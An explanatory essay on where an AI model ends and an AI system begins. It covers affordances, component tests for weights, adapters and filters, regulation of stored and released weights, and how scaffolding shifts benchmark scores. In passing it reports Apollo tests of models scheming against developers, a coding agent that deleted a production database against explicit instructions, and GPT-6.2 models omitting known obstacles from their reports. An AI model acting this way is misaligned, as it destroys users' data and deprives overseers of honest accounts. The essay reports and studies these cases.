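The distinction is hard to apply to the hacking manual. Suppose the manual is on a public website. Any system that could be given a web browser could read it there and learn from it as it would from a system prompt. By the definition of absolute capability, such a system was already capable of the attack, so pasting the manual into its prompt adds no absolute capability. On a strict reading, the same is true of most prompts, because almost any text in a prompt could also reach the system from outside.

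A system prompt is better described as changing what a system can do by default. The manual in the prompt is present on every run, whoever the user is, while the manual on the website helps only if somebody supplies a browser and the system finds the page. This is a weaker claim than saying the prompt changes the system's absolute capabilities, but it is enough to justify testing the system again.

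Scaffolding appears under both headings in the paper, in the title of the first type of system parameter and in a list of things that determine affordances, alongside interfaces and the devices through which a system acts. Sharkey and colleagues therefore distinguish scaffolding programs, which pass outputs from one system to another and affect affordances, from scaffolding prompts, which contain instructions for what each model should do with what it receives and shape capabilities.

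One example is Tree of Thought, a method in which one system proposes several possible next steps towards solving a problem, a second evaluates them, and only the most promising go forward. Relative to the system that proposes steps, the program around it is an outside resource, and so an affordance. But someone who uses the whole arrangement to solve puzzles would naturally regard the program as part of the system. Whether something is an affordance or a system parameter thus depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and nested systems have more than one reasonable boundary.

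The classification matters little, since they want auditors to examine both kinds of change. It mostly affects what the auditor looks for. After a change in affordances, the auditor mainly needs to find out what the system can now access, whereas after a change in prompts, the auditor needs to repeat the skill tests.

### Later uses of the terms

The vocabulary of affordances seems to have caught on more than the claim that models are systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* takes its definitions of capabilities, propensities and affordances from the 2023 paper but gives affordances a much larger role. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous, so the Playbook recommends concentrating on things outside the system that people can restrict today. It advises operators to give a system only the affordances its task requires.

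The Playbook also adds the separate idea of permissions, which are the actions a system is authorised to take. A system might have the technical means to log in to a social media site but permission only to read posts, or it might have permission to publish posts but no access to the site.

Permissions need care because some are only instructions. The Playbook mentions a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. The system had the affordance to do this despite lacking permission. In the terms of the 2023 paper, a prohibition in a system prompt is a system parameter that influences propensities but does not change the system's opportunities. Removing write access to the database would have restricted the system's affordances, which is much more dependable than an instruction.

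*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordances" differently, taking its definition from a 1991 paper by Gaver. It classifies an agent's own components and design as affordances, and actions such as running code as capabilities. Apollo's researchers place affordances in the system's surroundings. A reader who moves between the two frameworks could easily take "limit the affordances" as advice to redesign the agent when it meant cutting off the agent's internet access.

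### The component view

The recitals of the EU AI Act explain the reasons for its articles. Recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components of AI systems but adds that "they do not constitute AI systems on their own". To become systems, they need further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission applies this to AI agents in its guidance on the Act. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and will typically be an AI system because it will usually have some form of interface.

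Sun and colleagues agree with the recital and reply directly to the 2023 paper. They write that a model "can never be a system by itself", because a system takes in inputs from an environment and influences it, and a model can do neither. They argue that a model in isolation has no perception-action loop, which is a cycle of observing the surroundings, acting on them and observing again.

In the notation above, they require P to contain at least an interface and the configuration that connects it to the model. The two sides therefore disagree only about the case where P is empty.

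Sun and colleagues care about this case for a practical reason. Often one company trains a model and another builds the product, and a law may give them different duties. If every model is also a system, the company that trained the model could owe both sets of duties, including some that make no sense for it, such as writing instructions for hospital staff it will never deal with. Keeping the categories separate gives each company one role for each thing it supplies. Sun and colleagues regard this as the whole point of the distinction, and would revise or abandon the boundary if it stopped matching real differences in who controls what.

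### Is P ever empty?

Nobody has ever tested a model alone, because even the simplest test involves other components. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this point to safety tests. When Apollo Research reported that models had schemed against their developers in tests, some critics objected that the models wouldn't have done so without prompts that gave them a strong goal. But a language model does nothing without a prompt. The tests showed that some systems behave this way, and how much that matters depends on how likely people are to build such systems.

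P is often empty if it contains only the system parameters the paper lists. For example, a customer who sends a question through an API may use neither a system prompt nor a database, the two main types of parameter, and the question is an input, not a parameter. But this setup still has an interface and a sampling rule. P should include every setting that affects the result, and by that definition no running model has an empty P. Even an evaluator who avoids the need for a sampling rule by reading the model's probabilities directly has to choose the text and supply software to run the network.

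So Sun and colleagues are right that whatever acts on the world is always more than a model. But their argument also has a gap, because it leaves unclear what counts as an "interface". If a ten-line script that passes in text and prints the reply counts, then every running model is already inside a system, and "a model by itself" can only be a file that nobody is running. If the script doesn't count, they need to explain what would. Requiring a user interface, the recital's example, would be too strict, since an agent that repairs servers overnight may not have one.

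Requiring a perception-action loop is also too strict. A program that calculates credit scores takes in a form and returns a number, and it may never receive information about what the bank did next. It has no loop, but it influences its environment, so it is a system under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose. Influence on an environment is the better test, and a running model with a script attached can meet it as soon as somebody acts on its output.

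So the two sides barely disagree about anything that is running. Both would call the shoe shop's chatbot a system, and its system prompt part of that system but not of the model. Both would also accept that a test of the chatbot covers only one configuration. They still disagree about the status of weights that nobody is running, or that somebody has handed over without the rest of the system.

### Stored, stolen and openly released weights

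The two views differ on a very capable model that a developer has finished training and put in storage. On the component view, the stored model is a component, and rules about systems don't apply to it until somebody gives it an interface. On the generalisation view, it is already a system, with all of its absolute capabilities and none of its contextual ones. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that developers track and secure every copy of a highly capable model, which makes sense only if unused copies are a concern.

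If somebody steals the file, they get θ and A, but the developer's system prompt, filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. Weights outside the developer's control are dangerous because P is open, so whoever has them can add any prompt, tool or database. Treating a model as the case with an empty P could mislead an assessor here, because it makes the model sound like a weaker version of the product. An assessor of stolen weights needs to know what f(θ, A, P) could be for every P that a thief might plausibly try, rather than only for the P that the company has chosen, as when assessing its product.

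Nobody can test every P, and a thief can also fine-tune the model, which changes θ. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that evaluators can use fine-tuning themselves to partly make up for the P they cannot test. If they fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out a dangerous skill, the result may give a rough upper limit on what prompting alone could achieve.

Openly releasing a model's weights raises the same problem as theft, except that the release is deliberate and anyone can get the weights. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, lists open release among the changes in affordances that auditors should assess, along with giving a system internet access or tools. The 2023 paper recommends against releasing weights openly unless an audit has shown that the risks are small enough.

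The choice between the two views can change which models a law appears to cover. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor later vetoed. Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" with wording that came from definitions of AI systems and closely resembled the OECD's. Howard took the component view, on which bare weights don't fit such a definition, and concluded that the bill failed to cover any of the large models it was aimed at. On the generalisation view, the same wording could cover all of them.

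Howard proposed fixing the bill by changing "model" to "system" throughout, which would have moved the duty to ensure safety from those who release models to those who use them. He acknowledged that the amended bill would stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident, but wouldn't stop somebody from deliberately using a released model to do harm.

The objection behind this remedy is a serious problem for the generalisation view. Howard argued that nobody can reasonably guarantee the safety of a model that isn't yet part of a system, and that a law requiring such a guarantee before release therefore amounts to a ban on releasing large models. Part of the 2023 paper supports this. Sharkey and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. They hope that a better understanding of models' inner workings will eventually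 help, but describe that research as in its infancy.

Still, an assessor doesn't need a guarantee. Tests with demanding prompts, good tools and some fine-tuning can provide evidence about what a determined user could do with the weights, and a regulator could reasonably act on that evidence. How much evidence should be enough depends on the risk and the value of open release. Calling the weights a system doesn't settle the amount, but it means that anyone writing a rule about systems has to address it.

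There is also a practical argument for rules that apply to the weights. People build new applications on existing models every day, and *AI as systems not just models* concludes that nobody could identify all of these systems, let alone evaluate them. Thousands of them may use the same set of weights.

A law can cover weights without adopting the generalisation view, as the EU AI Act does by having separate rules for general-purpose models. A rule misses weights only when it mentions systems alone and its readers take the component view. Sun and colleagues advise lawmakers who want broader coverage to write it in explicitly rather than stretch a technical term. That would serve the purposes of the 2023 paper just as well. A rule that applies to "AI systems, and to the weights of AI models whether or not anyone is running them" covers a stored file of weights on either view.

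## Where does the model end and the rest of the system begin?

A rule about AI models works only if people can tell which parts of a product belong to the model. The EU AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and Sun and colleagues wrote their definitions partly to fill this gap. They give conceptual definitions that explain what models and systems are, and operational definitions for people who have to classify the parts of a real product.

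Conceptually, a model is a "computational construct" that makes inferences from inputs and serves, or is intended to serve, as the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. A system also makes inferences, but it takes its inputs from a physical or virtual environment, and its outputs influence one. Because intended roles count, a model in storage is still a model even though it isn't yet the core of a system. A model can contain other models, a system can contain other systems, and one system can contain several models.

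The operational definitions apply only to neural networks. Under them, a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Deep Blue, which used hand-written rules of chess, is a system under the conceptual definition but falls outside the operational one. Sun and colleagues accept this limit because regulators most need to deal with neural networks now. They expect the framework to last at least five to ten years, and the conceptual definitions to guide later revisions.

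### The component test

Sun and colleagues count something as part of a model if it meets two criteria: it is a component of the system, and it consists of trained parameters, meaning numbers that training adjusts. They simplified these from three criteria based on the OECD's 2024 memorandum, which describes a model as a core component of a system whose parameters change during the build phase and usually stay fixed after deployment.

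| Element | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's prompt | No, an input | No | No |
| Activations | No, temporary results | No | No |
| System prompt | Unclear | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if built into the system | No | No |
| Temperature | No, a setting | No | No |
| Filter with hand-written rules | Yes | No | No |
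| Trained filter | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a single model |

Activations are the numbers a network calculates on the way from input to output. People often call them "model activations", but they disappear after the calculation, and the next input produces new ones.

Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. The network gives each possible token *i* a score, zᵢ, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

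pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If "408" has a probability of 0.80 as the answer to 17 × 24 at a temperature (T) of 1, lowering T to 0.5 raises that probability to about 0.99. An operator can change the temperature in a second without training anything, so it isn't part of the model, even though it affects how often customers get a wrong answer.

The system prompt's status is "unclear" because Sun and colleagues treat it as an input in their tables but write in their explanation that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system. Either way, it is outside the model. Treating it as a component is better for a safety assessor, who needs it on the list of the system's parts, and fits the word "configuration" in the definition of a system.

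Architecture fails the test because it isn't trained. Sun and colleagues add it to the model separately, arguing that weights can't produce an inference without a specification of the calculations. They use "architecture" to mean this full specification, not just a family of designs such as the transformer.

The addition makes sense, but it introduces a criterion that isn't in the test, which is whether the weights could work without the part in question. By that criterion, other components could also count as part of the model, such as a language model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. A tokeniser isn't made of trained parameters in the usual sense, but the weights are useless without the one that came with them.

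### Adapters and mixtures of experts

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. If W is one of the network's tables of weights, LoRA trains two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A company can keep A and B in a separate file and attach them when needed.

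Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters, adjusts the model's weights and doesn't work alone. Another good reason to count it this way is that an operator can add the adapter's adjustment to the weights once, save the result, W′, and delete the adapter file, and the outputs will be the same apart from rounding. If the adapter counted as part of the rest of the system, this change in how the weights are stored would move it into the model, which would be odd.

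A company that serves fifty customers from one set of weights, with a different adapter for each, is therefore running fifty different models. Their files are nearly identical, but the models may behave quite differently.

A related technique, prompt tuning, is a more awkward case for the test. The developer trains a short sequence of numbers, which the software places in front of every input, where a system prompt would go. These numbers are trained parameters, so they belong to the model. A system prompt written in English doesn't, even though it could have much the same effect on the replies. The test sorts parts by how they were made, which can be a poor guide to what they do.

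A mixture of experts is a network that contains many smaller networks, or "experts", and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Sun and colleagues treat all of this as one model, including the experts that are idle for a given token. Their rule is that several trained parts form a single model when they produce one inference together and can't produce it separately.

### Routers and trained filters

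GPT-5's fast and slow models are separate models under the rule about single inferences, because each can answer a request without the other. GPT-5 is therefore a system, although its router and two models make it look like a mixture of experts on a larger scale.

If GPT-5's router is a few hand-written rules, it is ordinary software. If it is a trained network, it meets the operational definition of a model, since it takes in a request and infers where to send it. But it fits the conceptual definition less well, because it is hardly the core of GPT-5's reasoning or knowledge.

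A trained content filter raises the same difficulty. Suppose the shoe shop's filter is a small network that labels messages as acceptable or not. It passes the test because it is a component of the chatbot and consists of trained parameters, so someone could conclude that it is part of the language model. But the filter can label messages without the language model, so it is better to count it as a second model in the same system. This fits a later passage in which Sun and colleagues call filters and guardrails system-level components.

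Some filters are harder to separate from the model. A developer can train a small classifier to read the language model's activations and flag those that resemble the activations produced by harmful requests. The classifier doesn't work without the language model, which suggests that the two are one model. But the developer can remove the classifier without changing the language model's token probabilities. The rule doesn't clearly settle this case, because the classifier's inference (whether the request is harmful) differs from the language model's (which token comes next).

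Companies blur the boundary further by selling a model, its filters and a system prompt under one name. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes safety filtering in the product. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models similarly commits signatories to submit "Model Reports", and *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) lists the system prompt among the things these reports must include.

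Sun and colleagues respond that a company selling a bundle that contains a model is still the provider of that model. They also support an earlier proposal by Chin and Holtman that the provider of a new model should state in its documentation exactly where the model's boundaries are. This would help with the alarm classifier, because an assessor can work with either answer as long as the company gives one and keeps to it.

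### Databases, tools and memory

Sharkey and colleagues write that a retrieval database sometimes counts as part of the model and sometimes as part of the wider system. As an example of the first case, they cite a 2022 paper by Borgeaud and others, whose network has layers built to read retrieved passages, so its training takes the database into account. Their example of the second is a 2020 paper by Lewis and others, in which the software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

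Under the component test, the database is outside the model in both designs, because its documents are text and nobody trained them. In the 2022 design, the layers that process the passages belong to the model, but the passages don't. An operator can replace every document without training anything. That is a good practical reason to count the documents as part of the rest of the system, even though one could argue that the database belongs to the model for the same reason the architecture does, since a network trained with a database may work badly without it.

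Whether the part that searches the database is a model depends on how it searches. Sun and colleagues say it isn't one, since it merely retrieves data, and that is right for a search that matches keywords. But many retrieval systems use an embedding model, a trained network that turns each document and each question into a list of numbers, so that the software can look for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. This network is also a model by the component test, so the shoe shop's chatbot could contain three models.

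It is less certain whether the database is part of the system at all. Sun and colleagues say it is if it is "implemented as part of the system", but that condition doesn't help when this is the point in doubt. Their limitations section lists this as an open question, along with whether an agent's tools are part of the agent. The difficulty comes from the test's first step, because deciding whether something is a component of the system requires already knowing where the system ends. The operational definition leaves that open by allowing "any additional components".

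A reasonable way to decide whether something is part of the system is to ask who controls it. The shop built its order lookup and can change it or switch it off, so the lookup is part of the chatbot. If an agent browses the web and finds a courier's tracking page, the page is part of the environment, because the agent's operator doesn't control it. The browser and the settings that determine which sites the agent may visit are still part of the system. Sun and colleagues don't propose this criterion, but it fits their view that the definitions should follow real differences in who controls what.

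An agent's memory is easier to classify. If the agent saves notes as text and reads them back later, the notes are outside the model, like the documents in a database. If the developer instead fine-tunes the model on those notes, the information becomes part of the model's weights. Notes kept outside the model can still affect the agent's behaviour a great deal. Suparna Bhattacharya and colleagues, in a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML (2026), point out that each framework for building agents handles memory, spending limits and guardrails in its own way, so an agent's behaviour doesn't carry over from one framework to another.

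### Weights that keep changing

Most models' weights stay fixed after release, but a developer could let a model keep learning from its users. The OECD allows for this by saying that parameters "usually" remain fixed. When Sun and colleagues simplified the test, they dropped the criterion that parameters stay fixed, so weights that change after release still count as trained parameters and as part of the model.

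It is harder to decide whether Friday's weights are the same model as Monday's. Sun and colleagues leave open when a modification creates a new model. They also ask whether keeping the weights but changing the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its total before passing it on, would create a new model. Their definition suggests it would, because it treats the architecture as part of the model, and the architecture specifies every operation.

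In another ICML position paper, Vacslav Glukhov argues that a model's identity is a convention. Behaviour can't establish it, because two models could agree on every test anyone has run and differ on the next one, and neither can internal structure, because networks with different structures can compute the same function. For instance, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file of weights but not the outputs.

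Glukhov thinks people can keep treating models as stable objects but should specify which kind of sameness they mean. This is good advice for safety reports, where "we tested the same model" could mean that the file was identical, that it came from the same training run, or that it gave the same results on a particular set of tests. For a model that learns from its users, only the last could stay true for long, and somebody would have to keep repeating the tests to check.

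### Other ways to divide a system

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, divide AI systems into a decision model, data and an interface. They compare AI to an octopus, which changes colour and shape but always has three hearts and eight limbs, so a lasting definition should use the hearts and limbs. They want regulators to focus likewise on the parts every AI system has rather than on current products. Sun and colleagues adopted their pairing of conceptual and operational definitions but drew the boundaries in different places.

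Tomić and Štimac's decision model includes the statistical model that makes a forecast and the rule that turns the forecast into a choice. In a radiology tool, a network estimates the probability that a scan shows disease, and a threshold determines whether the tool flags the scan. In a language model, the sampling rule is the equivalent of the threshold. Temperature is a setting of the sampling rule, so it is part of Tomić and Štimac's decision model but not of Sun and colleagues' AI model.

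The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. Tomić and Štimac want regulators to check both the forecast and the choice for bias. A badly set threshold can harm patients even if the network's probabilities are accurate. Sun and colleagues want to know who is responsible for each part. If a hospital buys the network but sets the threshold itself, a definition that merges the two hides the hospital's role.

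Tomić and Štimac put training data inside the decision model because the data and the model's specification together determine what the model learns, but they also discuss the data's privacy under "data". Sun and colleagues say that training data falls within the scope of the model. It fails their own test, though, because it isn't made of parameters and a customer can run the model without seeing it. Training data is better described as a cause of the model than as a part of it, but a complaint about the data would still go to whoever did the training.

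Tomić and Štimac based their framework on five interviews, more than twenty position papers and other documents, and their own experience in the field. They call it an interpretive structure and acknowledge that others might add infrastructure as another component. The framework also has no obvious place for an agent's tools. This is a significant omission because the framework is meant to outlast changes in technology, and tools account for much of what agents can do.

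In a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues examine the same terms in the drafts of the AI Act that preceded the final political agreement. They list interfaces, sensors and conventional software among the things a system has besides its models. They argue that a model isn't usable until somebody adds such software, and that only a system can perform tasks. They offer no test for whether an individual part belongs to the model or to the rest of the system. They focus on what changes when a law puts duties on a component as well as on the finished product.

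The drafts differed on this point. In December 2022, the Council, which represents the governments of EU member states, proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of "foundation models", which are models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's proposal moved some duties to an earlier stage of production. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues caution that a company supplying only a model has fewer ways to deal with risks than one building a product for a known purpose. If the model comes as a software library that customers run themselves, its supplier may be unable to monitor how they use it. They conclude that duties should fit each supplier's position, and that a model's supplier should at least share the information that only it has.

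### Does it matter if the line is arbitrary?

Sun and colleagues concede that their boundaries could seem arbitrary, since words get their meaning from use and people have used "model" and "system" almost interchangeably for years. They reply that the line is only a tool for assigning responsibility. Companies can draw different lines in their contracts, as long as each duty belongs to an identifiable party. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a guide for policymakers, similarly assumes that there is no single correct definition of AI and treats definitions as choices with legal consequences.

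This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there must be a fact about where a model ends. But it doesn't show that the line should be drawn around the trained parameters. If the purpose is to assign responsibility, the line should fall where control passes from one party to another, regardless of which parts are trained.

If the model is defined as its trained parameters, the boundary between it and the rest of the system often matches the division of work between two companies fairly closely. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), most AI agents in 2025 and 2026 use general-purpose models from a small number of suppliers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The supplier trains the weights, and another company writes the prompts and connects the tools.

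Fine-tuning complicates this arrangement. Two clinics might use the same model, with one training a small adapter that makes replies shorter and the other writing twenty pages of instructions on how to assess chest pain. By the component test, only the clinic with the adapter has changed the model, even though the other clinic's instructions probably affect patients far more.

An alternative is to start from the parties involved. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes providers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and allocates duties using principles that include control and foreseeability. This approach suits the two clinics better because it considers what each could control and foresee. It is also harder to apply, because lawyers could argue at length about what a clinic should have foreseen, whereas records can show whether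 it trained an adapter.

Some definitions of a model also go out of date sooner than others. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues warn against defining foundation models by size unless lawmakers can update the figures quickly. In 2019, a language model with 340 million parameters counted as very large, and four years later Llama 2 had 70 billion. Defining the model as its trained parameters, however many there are, doesn't require a figure that goes out of date, and a regulator can check the boundary by finding out which files came out of training.

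The component test is therefore most useful for sorting a product into parts, before asking who controls each one. The clinic with the twenty pages of instructions would be responsible for the instructions but not for the model.

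## How much do the other components change what a model does?

Researchers can measure how much the other components matter by keeping a model's weights fixed, changing another component and repeating the test. Sometimes the result is almost the same. In other cases, the same model goes from failing most of a test to passing nearly all of it, and the cause can be as simple as whether the software saves the model's earlier reasoning.

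### Two settings in a puzzle benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 2D puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

The official scaffolding for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (the software around the model, also called a "harness") deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older messages instead of dropping them (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.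 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger difference for a later model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

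| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effect of reasoning effort depended on the scaffolding. Raising effort from low to max more than tripled the score in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Extra reasoning before each move may have partly made up for the reasoning the model had lost. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, with a total of $17,332 at max effort compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness.

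TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. The newer model is still far better, but about 37 of the 92 points in the original gap came from the harness. Changing the harness before the model might give a different split, because the two effects interact.

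ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. It now publishes scores from both.

### Converting gains into training compute

A ten-point gain may matter much more on one benchmark than on another, which makes it hard to compare the effect of a better prompt with that of, say, a web browser. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation a developer would need to get the same improvement without the added technique.

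Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores 60% on a test, or 70% if it can use a browser. If a model without a browser would need an amount C′ to reach 70%, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

so the browser has a gain of 5 if C′ is five times as large as C.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computation to train. By that estimate, the tools improved Toolformer's scores on those benchmarks more than training it with 20 times as much computation would have.

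| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Running cost, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, scaffolding for agents | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
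| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Only the first three techniques leave the model's weights unchanged. Toolformer's fine-tuning produces a new model, and the trained checker adds a second model. Davidson and colleagues grouped these techniques because they wanted to know how much anyone could improve a finished model cheaply. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

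These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers rather than their own experiments, so they had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, because a tool such as a calculator helps with far fewer tasks than extra training does. We also can't multiply the gains from two techniques to get their combined gain, because they may overlap.

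Developers have since trained some of these techniques into the weights. In 2023, step-by-step reasoning came from a line in the prompt. OpenAI now trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool, so asking them to think step by step probably adds much less than it used to. But the amount of reasoning is still a setting, and changing it can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5's multiplication.

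Training a technique into a model can also make the model depend on particular scaffolding. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffolding deleted that reasoning, even though the scaffolding did the same to every company's models.

### Does better scaffolding make a better agent?

Recent studies of agents mostly report differences in percentage points, some of them very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, on a set of software bugs called SWE-bench Verified Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of the bugs with SWE-Agent, which is scaffolding made for this kind of work, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffolding. GPT-5 fixed 46% with SWE-Agent and 12% with HAL's scaffolding.

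In this case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 22 points ahead of GPT-5 with either scaffolding. But a leaderboard that listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the general scaffolding and GPT-5 with SWE-Agent would put GPT-5 ahead by 12 points.

Changing the harness affects some models much more than others. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that cross languages, tested models in four harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of the tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model, scored 79.3% in Claude Code, which is higher than Claude Opus 4.8's score in Codex.

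METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that a company's models do not necessarily work best in that company's software. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in fairly simple scaffolding. One kind, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, generates several possible actions at each step and carries out only the highest rated.

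METR found no statistically significant difference between running models in their companies' own products and running them in ReAct or Triframe. It tested this because critics suspected that it was underestimating models by not using the companies' products. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, then resampled the results many times to see how often the company's product came out ahead. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%.

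METR also raised Claude Opus 4.5's token limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed. More tokens don't help much if the agent has already settled on a bad answer. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. Codex and Claude Code are mainly products for people who check in on the work, so they may have been at a disadvantage in tests without a user.

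*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small differences in success. Changing the scaffolding changed a model's pass rate by zero to eight points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. Each kind of scaffolding also had typical failures that recurred with different models. For instance, agents in OpenCode tended to idle until they ran out of time.

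These findings probably differ because the studies compared different things. METR's four set-ups were all competent ways to run a coding agent. HAL compared specialised scaffolding with general scaffolding, and ARC-AGI-3's official scaffolding deleted information that the model needed. Going from bad scaffolding to decent scaffolding can raise a score by dozens of points, while going from decent to elaborate often adds little. This reading is tentative because the studies are few and uneven, public harnesses differ in many ways at once, and few experiments isolate a single part.

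Small samples exaggerate some of the differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks with one kind of scaffolding and 6 with another. Rerunning the same setup could change a score by two tasks, so half of the four-task gap might be noise.

Scaffolding may make less difference to newer models, but the evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of a set of coding tasks, depending on the scaffolding, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range combines two models and covers fewer kinds of scaffolding, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The scores of two even newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, each varied by more than 20 points on other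 benchmarks.

The effect of scaffolding on model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across different scaffolding, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate was very uncertain. The paper also found that changing the scaffolding can change which tasks a system solves without changing its average score, which matters if one of those tasks is dangerous.

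### Prompts, filters and behaviour

Most of these tests measure whether an agent can do a job. Other components also affect whether it follows rules and reports honestly on its work.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the system card, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that instructions the company added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Because the instructions are in Codex, not the weights, a developer who builds a different agent on the same model would have to write similar ones.

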